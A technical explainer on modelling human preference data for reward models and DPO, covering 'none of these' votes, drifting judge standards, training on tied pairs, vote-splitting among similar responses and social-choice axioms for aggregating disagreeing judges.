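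Economists' usual remedy is the *nested logit* model. It puts the responses in one group, or nest, and leaves the outside option on its own. Responses in the nest share part of their noise, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much. The chance of rejection becomes

P(none) = 1 / (1 + [sum of exp(R(j)/λ) over all the responses]^λ)

When λ is 1, the responses share no noise and the formula is the same as before. As λ approaches 0, a judge increasingly accepts or rejects identical responses together. The table gives the chance that a judge rejects every response when each scores −2.

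| Responses shown | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| 16 | 32% | 65% | 79% |

The developer can't estimate λ by repeatedly showing judges the same two responses. On the first prompt, a λ of 1 with scores of −0.22 and −1.61 fits the counts of 40, 10 and 50 perfectly, but so does a λ of 0.5 with scores of −0.11 and −0.80. When judges see B alone, the first version predicts that 17% will accept it and the second predicts 31%. Showing some judges a single response would therefore let the developer estimate λ and check the acceptance rates in the earlier table, which all assume that λ is 1.

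Marketing research gives a further reason for caution, which the nested logit model doesn't address. In both models, improving a response can only make rejection less likely. But Dhar argues that consumers postpone a choice more often when the options are close in attractiveness. If so, when A is good and B is poor, improving B until it nearly matches A could lead more people to choose nothing. The developer can check whether people reject close pairs more often than the scores predict.

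The other concern, raised by Parker and Schrift, is that merely offering a "no choice" option can change which product people prefer. The outside-option model assumes it doesn't. On the first prompt, the model predicts that 80 of 100 judges would pick A if they had to choose. If the judges who rejected both guessed at random instead, only 65 would pick A. Removing the button for a randomly chosen group of judges would show which number is closer.

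### Standards that rise over time

The zero point moves if judges become harder to please, as they did on Arena, where "both are bad" votes became more common even for models that hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues found this in 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of fixed-version models. They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so differences in quality between pairs couldn't produce the trend. In 2024 alone, the share of these votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, slightly faster than over the whole period.

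Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "none of these" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. If we treat every other vote as an acceptance, this rise implies a drop of about 0.5 in each response's score under the outside-option model. The same response could therefore score 0.3 in the earlier period and −0.2 in the later one, going from acceptable to unacceptable.

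Part of the change came with new voters. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. Keeping the same voters wouldn't solve the problem, because returning voters also became harsher.

Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, "both are bad" rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner changed by no more than about 1.9 points in either direction (95% interval). The evidence that this share was stable is weaker for 2023. The share fell in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and only part of the fall later reversed.

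Raw rejection rates are therefore a poor measure of progress. Judges' standards rose as the models improved. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the start.

Chen and colleagues propose correcting absolute judgements by *re-anchoring* them. The developer keeps some unchanged models in the comparisons as a reference and uses them to measure how much harsher judges have become. If rejections of the reference pairs rise from 15% to 21% while rejections of another assistant's pairs rise from 20% to 26%, the whole increase comes from the change in standards, and the assistant's corrected figure stays at 20%.

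They tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that change from the votes on its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the drift is mostly but not entirely the same across models.

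The correction has limits. The reference models answer new prompts each month, so a change in what people ask can look like a change in standards. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts but couldn't fully rule this out, because the data didn't include the text. They note that a fixed set of prompts with saved responses would be a stricter reference. They can't tell whether people demanded more or just noticed more mistakes. Arena's visitors, who chose to spend time comparing language models, may also not behave like paid judges. The votes end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising at the same rate.

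Removing the drift isn't always right either. If people now need more from an assistant than they did in 2023, a developer who wants to satisfy them should train on the current standard. The developer would then need to adjust older rejections to match recent ones. Either way, the developer needs the date of every rejection and some responses that judges see again in each period.

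## Training reward models on tied pairs

Training a reward model on tied pairs also affects its scores for responses that nobody has judged. Suppose a judge calls two explanations of inflation, y₁ and y₂, equally good, and let d be the reward margin r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The slope of the loss that the developer chooses for this pair determines how strongly training changes d and in which direction.

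### Four ways to use a tied pair

The developer can drop the pair. It then adds nothing to the loss, and d ends up wherever the other pairs take it.

Another choice is to label the pair half and half, which is the half-win rule written as a loss:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when the margin d is zero, so it pulls d towards zero from either side. OpenAI labelled ties this way in 2021 for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the idea to graded answers, so "slightly better" might count as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss. Its theory supports using finer labels if the average label for a pair equals the probability that a judge prefers the first response, which means a tie must represent an equal chance of either response being preferred.

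The developer can also name a winner but require a smaller margin from close pairs. If y₁ is the nominal winner and m is the required margin,

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Meta used this loss for Llama 2 in 2023. Its judges rated how much better the winner was, and m fell from a high value for "significantly better" to zero for "negligibly better" or "unsure". But a smaller m only weakens the push on the winner's score. With m = 0 and d = 1, training still widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 0.27. If a coin toss picks the nominal winner, the two possible pushes average out to the push from a half-and-half label, but training applies only one of them to any given pair.

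Finally, the developer can use a tie-aware loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of a tie under the Davidson or Rao–Kupper model. For Davidson, with tie parameter δ,

loss = log(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + δ) − log δ

For Rao–Kupper, with threshold η = log θ,

loss = −log σ(d − η) − log σ(−d − η) − log(θ² − 1)

For a tied pair, the Rao–Kupper loss works as if each response had to beat the other by η. Both can't, so the loss is lowest when their rewards are equal. In both models, the loss for a pair with a winner is the negative logarithm of the model's probability that the winner wins.

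All of these losses depend only on d, so they also work in DPO. As Chen and colleagues point out in their study of ties in DPO, the formula that turns a language model's probabilities into rewards doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

### How hard each loss pushes

The table gives the slope of each loss at four margins. The slope measures how strongly the loss pulls the margin towards zero on a tied pair, or increases it on a clear win.

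| Pair and loss | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, half-and-half | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Tie, Davidson | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Tie, Rao–Kupper | 0 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Win, Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Win, Davidson | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Win, Rao–Kupper | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The tie parameters, θ = 3 for Rao–Kupper and δ = 2 for Davidson, follow Chen and colleagues. With these values, both models give two equally good responses a 50% chance of tying.

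With δ = 2, the Davidson model gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons at half the margin, with a tie whenever they disagree. Its loss on a tied pair therefore pulls the two rewards together as strongly as a half-and-half label would at half the margin. A tie at d = 1 is still fairly likely, so the pull there is weak. At large margins, ties are much less probable under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson, and the pull approaches 1 instead of ½. A judge who clicks "tie" by mistake on a very unequal pair therefore does more damage under Rao–Kupper.

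The strength of the pull depends on the tie parameter. Lowering θ from 3 to 1.65 makes ties rarer, so each tie is stronger evidence that the two options are close, and the Rao–Kupper pull at d = 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.44. As δ approaches zero, the Davidson pull rises towards 0.23, the pull of a half-and-half label.

A tie-aware loss also changes training on clear wins, so switching to one has an effect even if the data contain no ties. Bradley–Terry trains the winner only to score higher than the loser, while Rao–Kupper trains it to score higher by more than the threshold, which is log 3, or 1.10. At any score margin d, Rao–Kupper therefore pushes the scores apart as strongly as Bradley–Terry would at d − 1.10. Davidson pushes less than Rao–Kupper at small margins but more once d passes about 2.2.

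### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested the two tie-aware losses in DPO. For translation, the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored each against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. The Chinese–English data had about 16,000 pairs in total and the French–English data about 800, and half the pairs were ties.

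For summarization, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a set of summaries that people had compared in pairs. The judges had picked a winner every time, so the data contained no ties. To create some, the researchers trained a DPO model on all the pairs and, for each prompt, relabelled the pair with the smallest reward margin as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

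They trained ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and again with the ties added, treating the nominal winner of each tie as a real winner. They trained the two tie-aware variants on both the clear pairs and the ties. For each method, they tried a range of values of β, the constant that sets how strongly DPO keeps the model near its starting point.

The table shows the best score for each method, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model in brackets. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. The summarization score is how often an automatic judge, PairRM, preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

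| Task | Before DPO | DPO, clear pairs | DPO, ties added | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, BLEURT | 61.6 | 67.1 (29) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (12) | 67.1 (13) |
| French–English, BLEURT | 74.8 | 76.5 (11) | 76.4 (8.5) | 76.6 (13) | 76.6 (10) |
| Summaries, win rate | 37.5% | 71.5% (57) | 69.5% (71) | 68.0% (12) | 71.5% (54) |

On Chinese–English translation, adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered the BLEURT score by half a point. The tie-aware losses restored the score and moved the model less than half as far from its starting point as DPO trained only on clear pairs did.

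The best summarization scores are harder to compare, because each is based on only 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing models at similar distances is more informative. At a distance of about 10, DPO on clear pairs won 64% of comparisons and the Davidson variant won 67%. Rao–Kupper won 68% at about 12, while ordinary DPO with ties won only 57% at 17.

The French results are weaker evidence for the tie-aware losses than the BLEURT scores suggest. Ordinary DPO did almost as well after adding tied pairs to its training data. The Rao–Kupper model with the best BLEURT score wrote translations about 20% longer than the references and scored only 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference wording. Ordinary DPO scored about 39 on BLEU, with or without ties.

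Distance from the starting model matters because a model that has moved far from it may have raised its score by exploiting the measure. The table leaves out one Chinese–English run, in which ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 reached a BLEURT score of 67.7 at a distance of 174. Its translations were three times as long as the references, and its score on COMET, another automatic measure, fell from 77.9 before training to 70.2.

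### Why ties keep the model close to its start

Chen and colleagues explain the smaller distances by considering what DPO would learn from unlimited data. If judges are equally likely to prefer either response, the ideal margin is zero, so the trained model keeps the same ratio between the two responses' probabilities as the reference model.

DPO also starts with a margin of zero on every pair, because the model begins as a copy of the reference. A tie-aware loss therefore has zero gradient on tied pairs at first, and starts to affect them only when training on other pairs moves their margins away from zero. Ordinary DPO immediately favors the response labeled as the winner, with a gradient weight of 0.5, even if the label is no better than chance.

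In the summarization data, the winner labels on tied pairs seem to have carried almost no useful information. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained with ordinary DPO at β = 0.3, the win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% for the original labels. The tie-aware variants reached 68.0% and 68.8% at the same β.

It is less certain that developers need ties to keep a model close to the starting model, because raising β has a similar effect. The Chinese–English translation tests of DPO on clear pairs stopped at β = 1.55. There, the model still scored 67.1 and its distance from the starting model was still falling, so a larger β might have closed some of the gap.

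The published version of the study, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also reports gains over DPO in mathematical reasoning and further gains in translation. Chen and colleagues defined ties differently in these experiments. In the additional translation test, they called two responses tied when automatic measures ranked them in different orders. For GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, they sampled eight answers and, if all eight were correct, picked two at random as a tie. They attributed the mathematics gains to the trained model keeping more of its correct answers.

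The mathematics ties are the most convincing because both answers are right. Disagreement between measures is weaker evidence of equality. One translation may be accurate but clumsy and the other fluent but wrong, so they are hard to compare but not necessarily equally good.

### TODO

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also put the Rao–Kupper loss into DPO, with a threshold of 0.5, which gives two equally good responses about a 24% chance of a tie. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties. Two responses counted as tied if they had the same quality score, a weighted combination of automatic ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the response expressed confidence.

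Developers who don't check for ties can easily train on tied pairs as if one response had won. Guo and colleagues found a pair in a popular version of UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 had given both responses a score of 8.5. Both responses said that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and they differed mainly in wording and format, but the dataset still labels one as preferred.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO by training Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. They report that their method predicted preferences more accurately on 1,500 new pairs from UltraFeedback and on Reward Bench, a public test of reward models. It also did better on MT Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation.

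The tie-aware method also beat DPO on preference data without ties. On such data, the two losses differ only in the threshold, so the gain must come from how the threshold changes the updates from clear wins. To measure what ties contribute, a developer would have to train with the same tie-aware loss on data with and without them.

The 1,500 test pairs contained no ties, so accuracy on them can't show whether the model learned to recognise equally good responses. With a threshold of 0.5, a tie is also never the most probable outcome, because that would require a threshold above log 2 (about 0.69).

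### What forced choices do to the margins

Most preference datasets contain no ties because judges had no tie button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects a reward model. They assume that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. If the true margin is d, a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns

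d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d)) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned margin is too small. With θ = 5, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true margin of 5 becomes 4.06. The reduction never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.96 for this θ, so pairs with small margins lose a larger share of their margin than pairs with large ones. The order within each pair stays the same.

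The half-and-half label shrinks margins in the same way. Forced choices may shrink them less than the formula implies if judges who would have called a tie still lean the right way. If those judges pick the response with the higher noisy total, the margins don't shrink at all, because the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Jenadeleh and colleagues' dot-counting experiment suggests that people who are unsure often do lean the right way, so it is probably too pessimistic to assume they choose at random.

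Liu and colleagues propose a correction for data without ties. During training, they treat the network's margin as the shrunken one, solve the equation for the true margin, and put that larger value into the Bradley–Terry loss. As printed, this correction seems to shrink the margins a second time. In the example with a true margin of 1, the loss is smallest when the value put into it is 0.58, so the network's own margin would settle at about 0.33 instead of rising to 1.

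The corrected version still did better in their tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Pythia-160M, a very small model, predicted 53.3% of held-out preferences after ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. With the correction, Pythia-2.8B beat its DPO counterpart in 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. If training differentiates through the correction, the early updates are 1.8 times as strong as in ordinary DPO. That may have helped the small model, which trained for only one pass through the data.

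They also tested a tie-aware loss on ties that language models had labelled. They prompted Llama 3 and Qwen2 to judge whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Chatbot Arena's visitors called ties far more often, in nearly a fifth of their votes.

Liu and colleagues then mixed these ties with clear pairs in different proportions. The tie-aware model's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the data contained only ties. But training a tie-aware version of DPO only on ties should leave the model unchanged, since every margin starts at zero. The all-ties result therefore suggests that the starting model was better than one trained with DPO on doubtful winners. This is good evidence against treating ties as wins, but it doesn't show that the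 model learned anything useful from ties.

### Who declared the ties

None of these experiments used ties that people had declared.

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Source of the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | BLEURT scores | Closest BLEURT scores, or measures that disagree |
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | People | Smallest margin in a DPO model |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness of the answers | All eight answers correct |
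| Guo and colleagues | Automatic quality scores | Equal quality scores |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Llama 3 or Qwen2 |

Chen et al. and Liu et al. both list the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. People may call a tie for reasons that don't affect an automatic score, such as boredom. In the main translation experiment, BLEURT both defined the ties and measured the results, so the ties were accurate by the test's own standard. Human ties are likely to be noisier, and noise hurts the Rao–Kupper loss most because that loss pulls strongly at large margins.

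Chen and colleagues' main comparison and Liu and colleagues' tests don't show that a tie-aware loss is better than the simpler option of giving ordinary DPO a half-and-half label for each tie. Both gave ordinary DPO a nominal winner for each tie instead.

### What developers lose by dropping ties

Dropping close pairs is still common. Llama 3's developers kept only pairs in which judges had called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several responses and used a reward model to select the best and worst. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was stricter, keeping only its "much better" answers.

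Chen and colleagues' results support dropping ties when the only alternative is to treat them as wins. But dropping ties changes the mix of prompts. On Chatbot Arena, Tang and colleagues found that draws were more common on the easiest and most objective queries. If judges call ties on 40% of factual prompts and 20% of creative ones, removing the ties turns an even mix of the two into one that is only 43% factual. The reward model is then trained on fewer factual prompts than creative ones, although users may ask equal numbers of both.

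Training on tied pairs also changes which distinctions the network learns. Suppose a response earns *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being long. In 100 pairs, one response is correct and long while the other is wrong and short, and judges prefer the correct one 90 times. In another 100 pairs, both responses are correct but one is longer, and judges call every pair a tie.

The clear pairs determine only the sum of the weights, a + b = log 9, or about 2.20. If training starts both weights at zero, it raises them equally, to 1.10 each. The network then always ranks the longer of two correct answers higher, and predicts that judges will prefer it 75% of the time. Adding the ties with half-and-half labels fixes this, because they are the only evidence in the data that judges don't care about length. The best fit is then a = 2.20 and b = 0.

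Chen and colleagues measured something similar on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese–English translations held out from training. The table gives the average reward margin and its standard deviation for models trained with β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
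| Davidson | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model's margins on tied pairs were spread about as widely as those on clear pairs. A margin of 13 implies odds of more than 400,000 to 1 that judges prefer one translation, even though the BLEURT scores of the two were nearly equal. Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrank every margin, but the spread on tied pairs was still twice the average margin on clear ones. With the tie-aware losses, the spread was less than half that average. A large margin from those models is therefore much better evidence that one translation is better.

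Training on ties makes a reward model somewhat less accurate on clear pairs. Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to label each new pair as a win or a tie. The model trained on clear pairs labelled 87% of clear pairs correctly but only 33% of ties. The Rao–Kupper model labelled 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties correctly. A developer who uses the reward model mainly to reject bad responses may prefer the model trained on clear pairs. One who uses it to choose among several good responses has more to gain from the Rao–Kupper model, because arbitrary margins would otherwise decide which response wins.

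Keeping ties can also teach the network the judges' mistakes. If judges call two programs equal because they missed a bug in one, any loss that pulls the margin to zero teaches the network to ignore the bug. Developers should therefore check a sample of ties before training on them, especially for prompts that need expert knowledge.

For ties that pass this check, the half-and-half label is easiest to try because it needs only a small change to ordinary pairwise code. A Davidson loss is worth the extra work if the size of the margins matters. Chen and colleagues fixed its tie parameter in advance and didn't tune it, but a developer whose ties come from human annotators can train it along with the network.

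## When one score cannot represent the judgements

A reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging and which other responses are shown. That score can't represent the judgements when several responses are nearly the same or when judges want different things. In either case, changing the format of the question can change which response ranks first, even if nobody's preferences change.

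### Similar options

Suppose a chatbot guesses a user's favourite pet, and judges compare the guesses "dog" and "cat". Half prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both guesses the same score. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds a third guess, "feline". Cat lovers don't care whether the guess is "cat" or "feline", so they choose between the two at random.

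When judges compare the guesses in pairs, every comparison still splits evenly, so all three guesses get the same score. But if 100 judges pick the best of the three, 50 pick "dog", 25 pick "cat" and 25 pick "feline". Luce's rule then scores "dog" higher than "cat" by log 2, or about 0.69. Because the rule assumes IIA, it can't account for "feline" taking votes only from "cat".

Full rankings give a third result. Suppose each judge also orders the two synonyms at random.

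| Question and method | Score of "dog", if "cat" has 0 |
|---|---|
| Every pair, Bradley–Terry | 0 |
| Best of three, Luce's rule | 0.69 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 0 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | −0.25 |

"Dog" comes last under Plackett–Luce because a cat lover who ranks "cat" first always ranks "feline" second. The model counts that second pick as further evidence against "dog", although it comes from the same preference as the first.

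### When the more popular answer loses

Vote-splitting can also put the less popular kind of response first. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of judges prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. If a choice set contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the two popular ones get 30% of the picks each and the third gets 40%. The third response's fitted score is then higher than each of the others' by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

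Xu and colleagues work out the general condition under which the more popular kind of response gets the lower score. They assume that judges care only about the kind of response and that the reward model gives each kind one score. If the two kinds had equal scores, Luce's rule would predict that each wins in proportion to the number of places it fills in the set of options. A kind that wins less often than that gets the lower score. With enough data, this happens to the popular kind if the share of judges who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the places, counting only sets that contain both kinds.

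In pairs, that average share is always one half, so the more popular kind wins. In larger sets, the share depends on how often the language model writes each kind. If it writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the average share in sets of four is 66%, so the popular kind loses if 60% of judges prefer it. The problem is therefore worse when the language model already writes mostly what people want.

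Xu and colleagues also tested this with a real reward model and the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, and was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the options were one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

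The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. The one trained on sets of four predicted fewer than half correctly, because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. In each set, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. Xu and colleagues used simulated judges and report results for only one prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results.

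They suggest that splitting each answer into pairs might help, but this doesn't work if judges name only the best response. In the sets of four, each time GPT-3.5 is named best it wins three pairs, while each time GPT-4 is named best GPT-3.5 loses only one. Over 100 questions, GPT-3.5 wins 90 pairs to GPT-4's 70, so it still comes first. Splitting works in the pet example because judges give full rankings.

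Some training methods have a similar problem even with pairs. *Inclusive learning*, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, treats the language model's probability of writing a response as that response's worth. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one idea to another, and the popular idea has 10 equivalent wordings while the other has 100. Each wording of the popular idea should then be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other, so the popular idea gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour longer answers, which can be worded in more ways.

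### Judges who disagree

Comparing options in pairs doesn't solve the problem when judges have different preferences. Suppose 60 judges rank three explanations of inflation in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. The table gives the scores from three kinds of question.

| Question | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First |
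|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, equally often | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 | B |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 0 | 0.49 | −0.80 | B |
| "Which is best?" | 0 | −0.41 | No finite score | A |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B. It predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. B leads because of its 100 wins over C, and without C in the data, A would come first.

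The order also depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. If judges compare A with B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get equal scores. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first.

### Total wins and the Borda count

If every pair appears equally often, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so the model ranks options by their total wins, which here puts B first with 140, A second with 120 and C last with 40.

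The *Borda count* gives this order. It is a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. A gets two points from each of 60 judges and none from the other 40, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count whenever something that affects the judgements, such as the judge's identity, is missing from the model's input. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, option scores that can take any value, and a penalty that keeps the scores finite. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports the same link for DPO.

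Real training meets these conditions only roughly. A reward model can't give every response an arbitrary score, and its training pairs aren't a uniform sample of possible responses. The responses in those pairs usually come from a language model, so a response's win rate depends on what that model tends to generate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 judges who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, A still has 120 wins, but C now has 100 and B only 80, so A moves from second place to first.

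### Near-copies in pairwise data

Ranking by total wins also makes the order sensitive to duplicates. Suppose 60 judges rank A, B, C, another 30 rank B, C, A and 10 rank C, A, B. Across all pairwise comparisons, A has 130 wins and B has 120, so A ranks first. If the developer adds an exact copy of C, and judges split evenly between C and the copy, A has 190 wins and B has 210, so B ranks first.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | First |
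|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 130 | 120 | 50 | A |
| With a copy of C | 190 | 210 | 100 | B |

B overtakes A when a copy of C is added, because B beats C by 90 to 10, while A beats C by only 60 to 40. B's advantage against C is then counted twice, though the copy adds no information about A or B.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-copy of a response barely change any score. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement, even when the data show exactly how often each response beats every other.

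To fix this, they weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two split roughly the original's weight. In the example, C and its copy would each get half of C's original weight, and A would stay first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-copies if judges value similar responses similarly. Whether this condition holds depends on how the developer measures similarity. For example, two answers to a sum may differ by one digit, and a measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies even though one is wrong.

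Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate three kinds of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but hardly changed the average scores under the weighted fit. They built this case to show the problem, and they make no claim about how common near-copies are in real data.

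### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also don't show how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. A minority need the information badly. Training on everyone's comparisons lowers the score of responses that mention the grant, even if those responses do more good on average.

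A better method of fitting the scores can't solve this problem in general. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two judges, each following their own Bradley–Terry model, no method can always recover the average of their scores. Suppose two judges contribute equally to the data, and A beats B in 60% of their comparisons. If each picks A 60% of the time, A's average score margin over B is 0.41. If one picks A 99.99% of the time and the other 20.01%, A still wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, but the average margin is about 3.9.

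Averaging how strongly people feel isn't always desirable either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Judging the methods by axioms

If there is no single true score, a developer can instead ask what properties a fair method should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes two such properties from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires the method to rank one response above another if every judge prefers the first. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns that ranking.

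In the 60/40 example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so majority consistency requires the order A, B, C. Bradley–Terry violates this by putting B first. It still satisfies Pareto optimality here, because everyone prefers B to C and the model ranks B above C. When each option has its own score and every pair appears equally often, an option that everyone prefers to another also wins more comparisons in total, so it ranks higher.

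Ge and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry can fail both tests when the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For example, a majority of judges might value two features equally, while the others dislike the first feature and ignore the second. For some sets of responses, the fit puts nearly all its weight on the first feature. If one of two almost identical responses has slightly less of the first feature and rather more of the second, both groups prefer it, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

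*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto failures remain possible even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. It also shows that a linear reward can satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly and the differences are all equally large, though majority consistency can still fail under those conditions.

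Ge and colleagues propose a different method, which counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote. It then considers the responses that a linear reward can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest count. It fills the other places in the same way. The method satisfies both axioms and puts A first in the 60/40 example. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a trainable linear method that breaks the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data.

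How much these failures matter is debatable. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of judges grows, and they think Pareto optimality matters more when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Majority consistency is also open to dispute. In the 60/40 example, A is the last choice of 40 judges and B is nobody's last choice, so a developer looking for a compromise could reasonably prefer B.

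### Choosing responses without a single score

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the score with a model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. It then looks for a policy (a probability of giving each response) that no other policy beats on average. In the 60/40 example, this policy always gives A.

The method is most useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40 judges rank A > B > C, 35 rank B > C > A, and 25 rank C > A > B. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The best policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and wins half its comparisons with each response. Choosing a policy this way corresponds to a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. However, moving a response up in some judges' rankings can make the policy give it less often.

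Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of judges prefer one response and 49% another, both Nash learning and ordinary reward maximisation always give the first. They want each response's probability to reflect the share of judges who like it best. Choosing a judge at random and giving that judge's favourite would match these shares exactly, so in the 60/40 example it would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

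Pairwise data aren't always enough to determine those shares. If half the judges rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of the judges rank B first, whereas none do in the first case.

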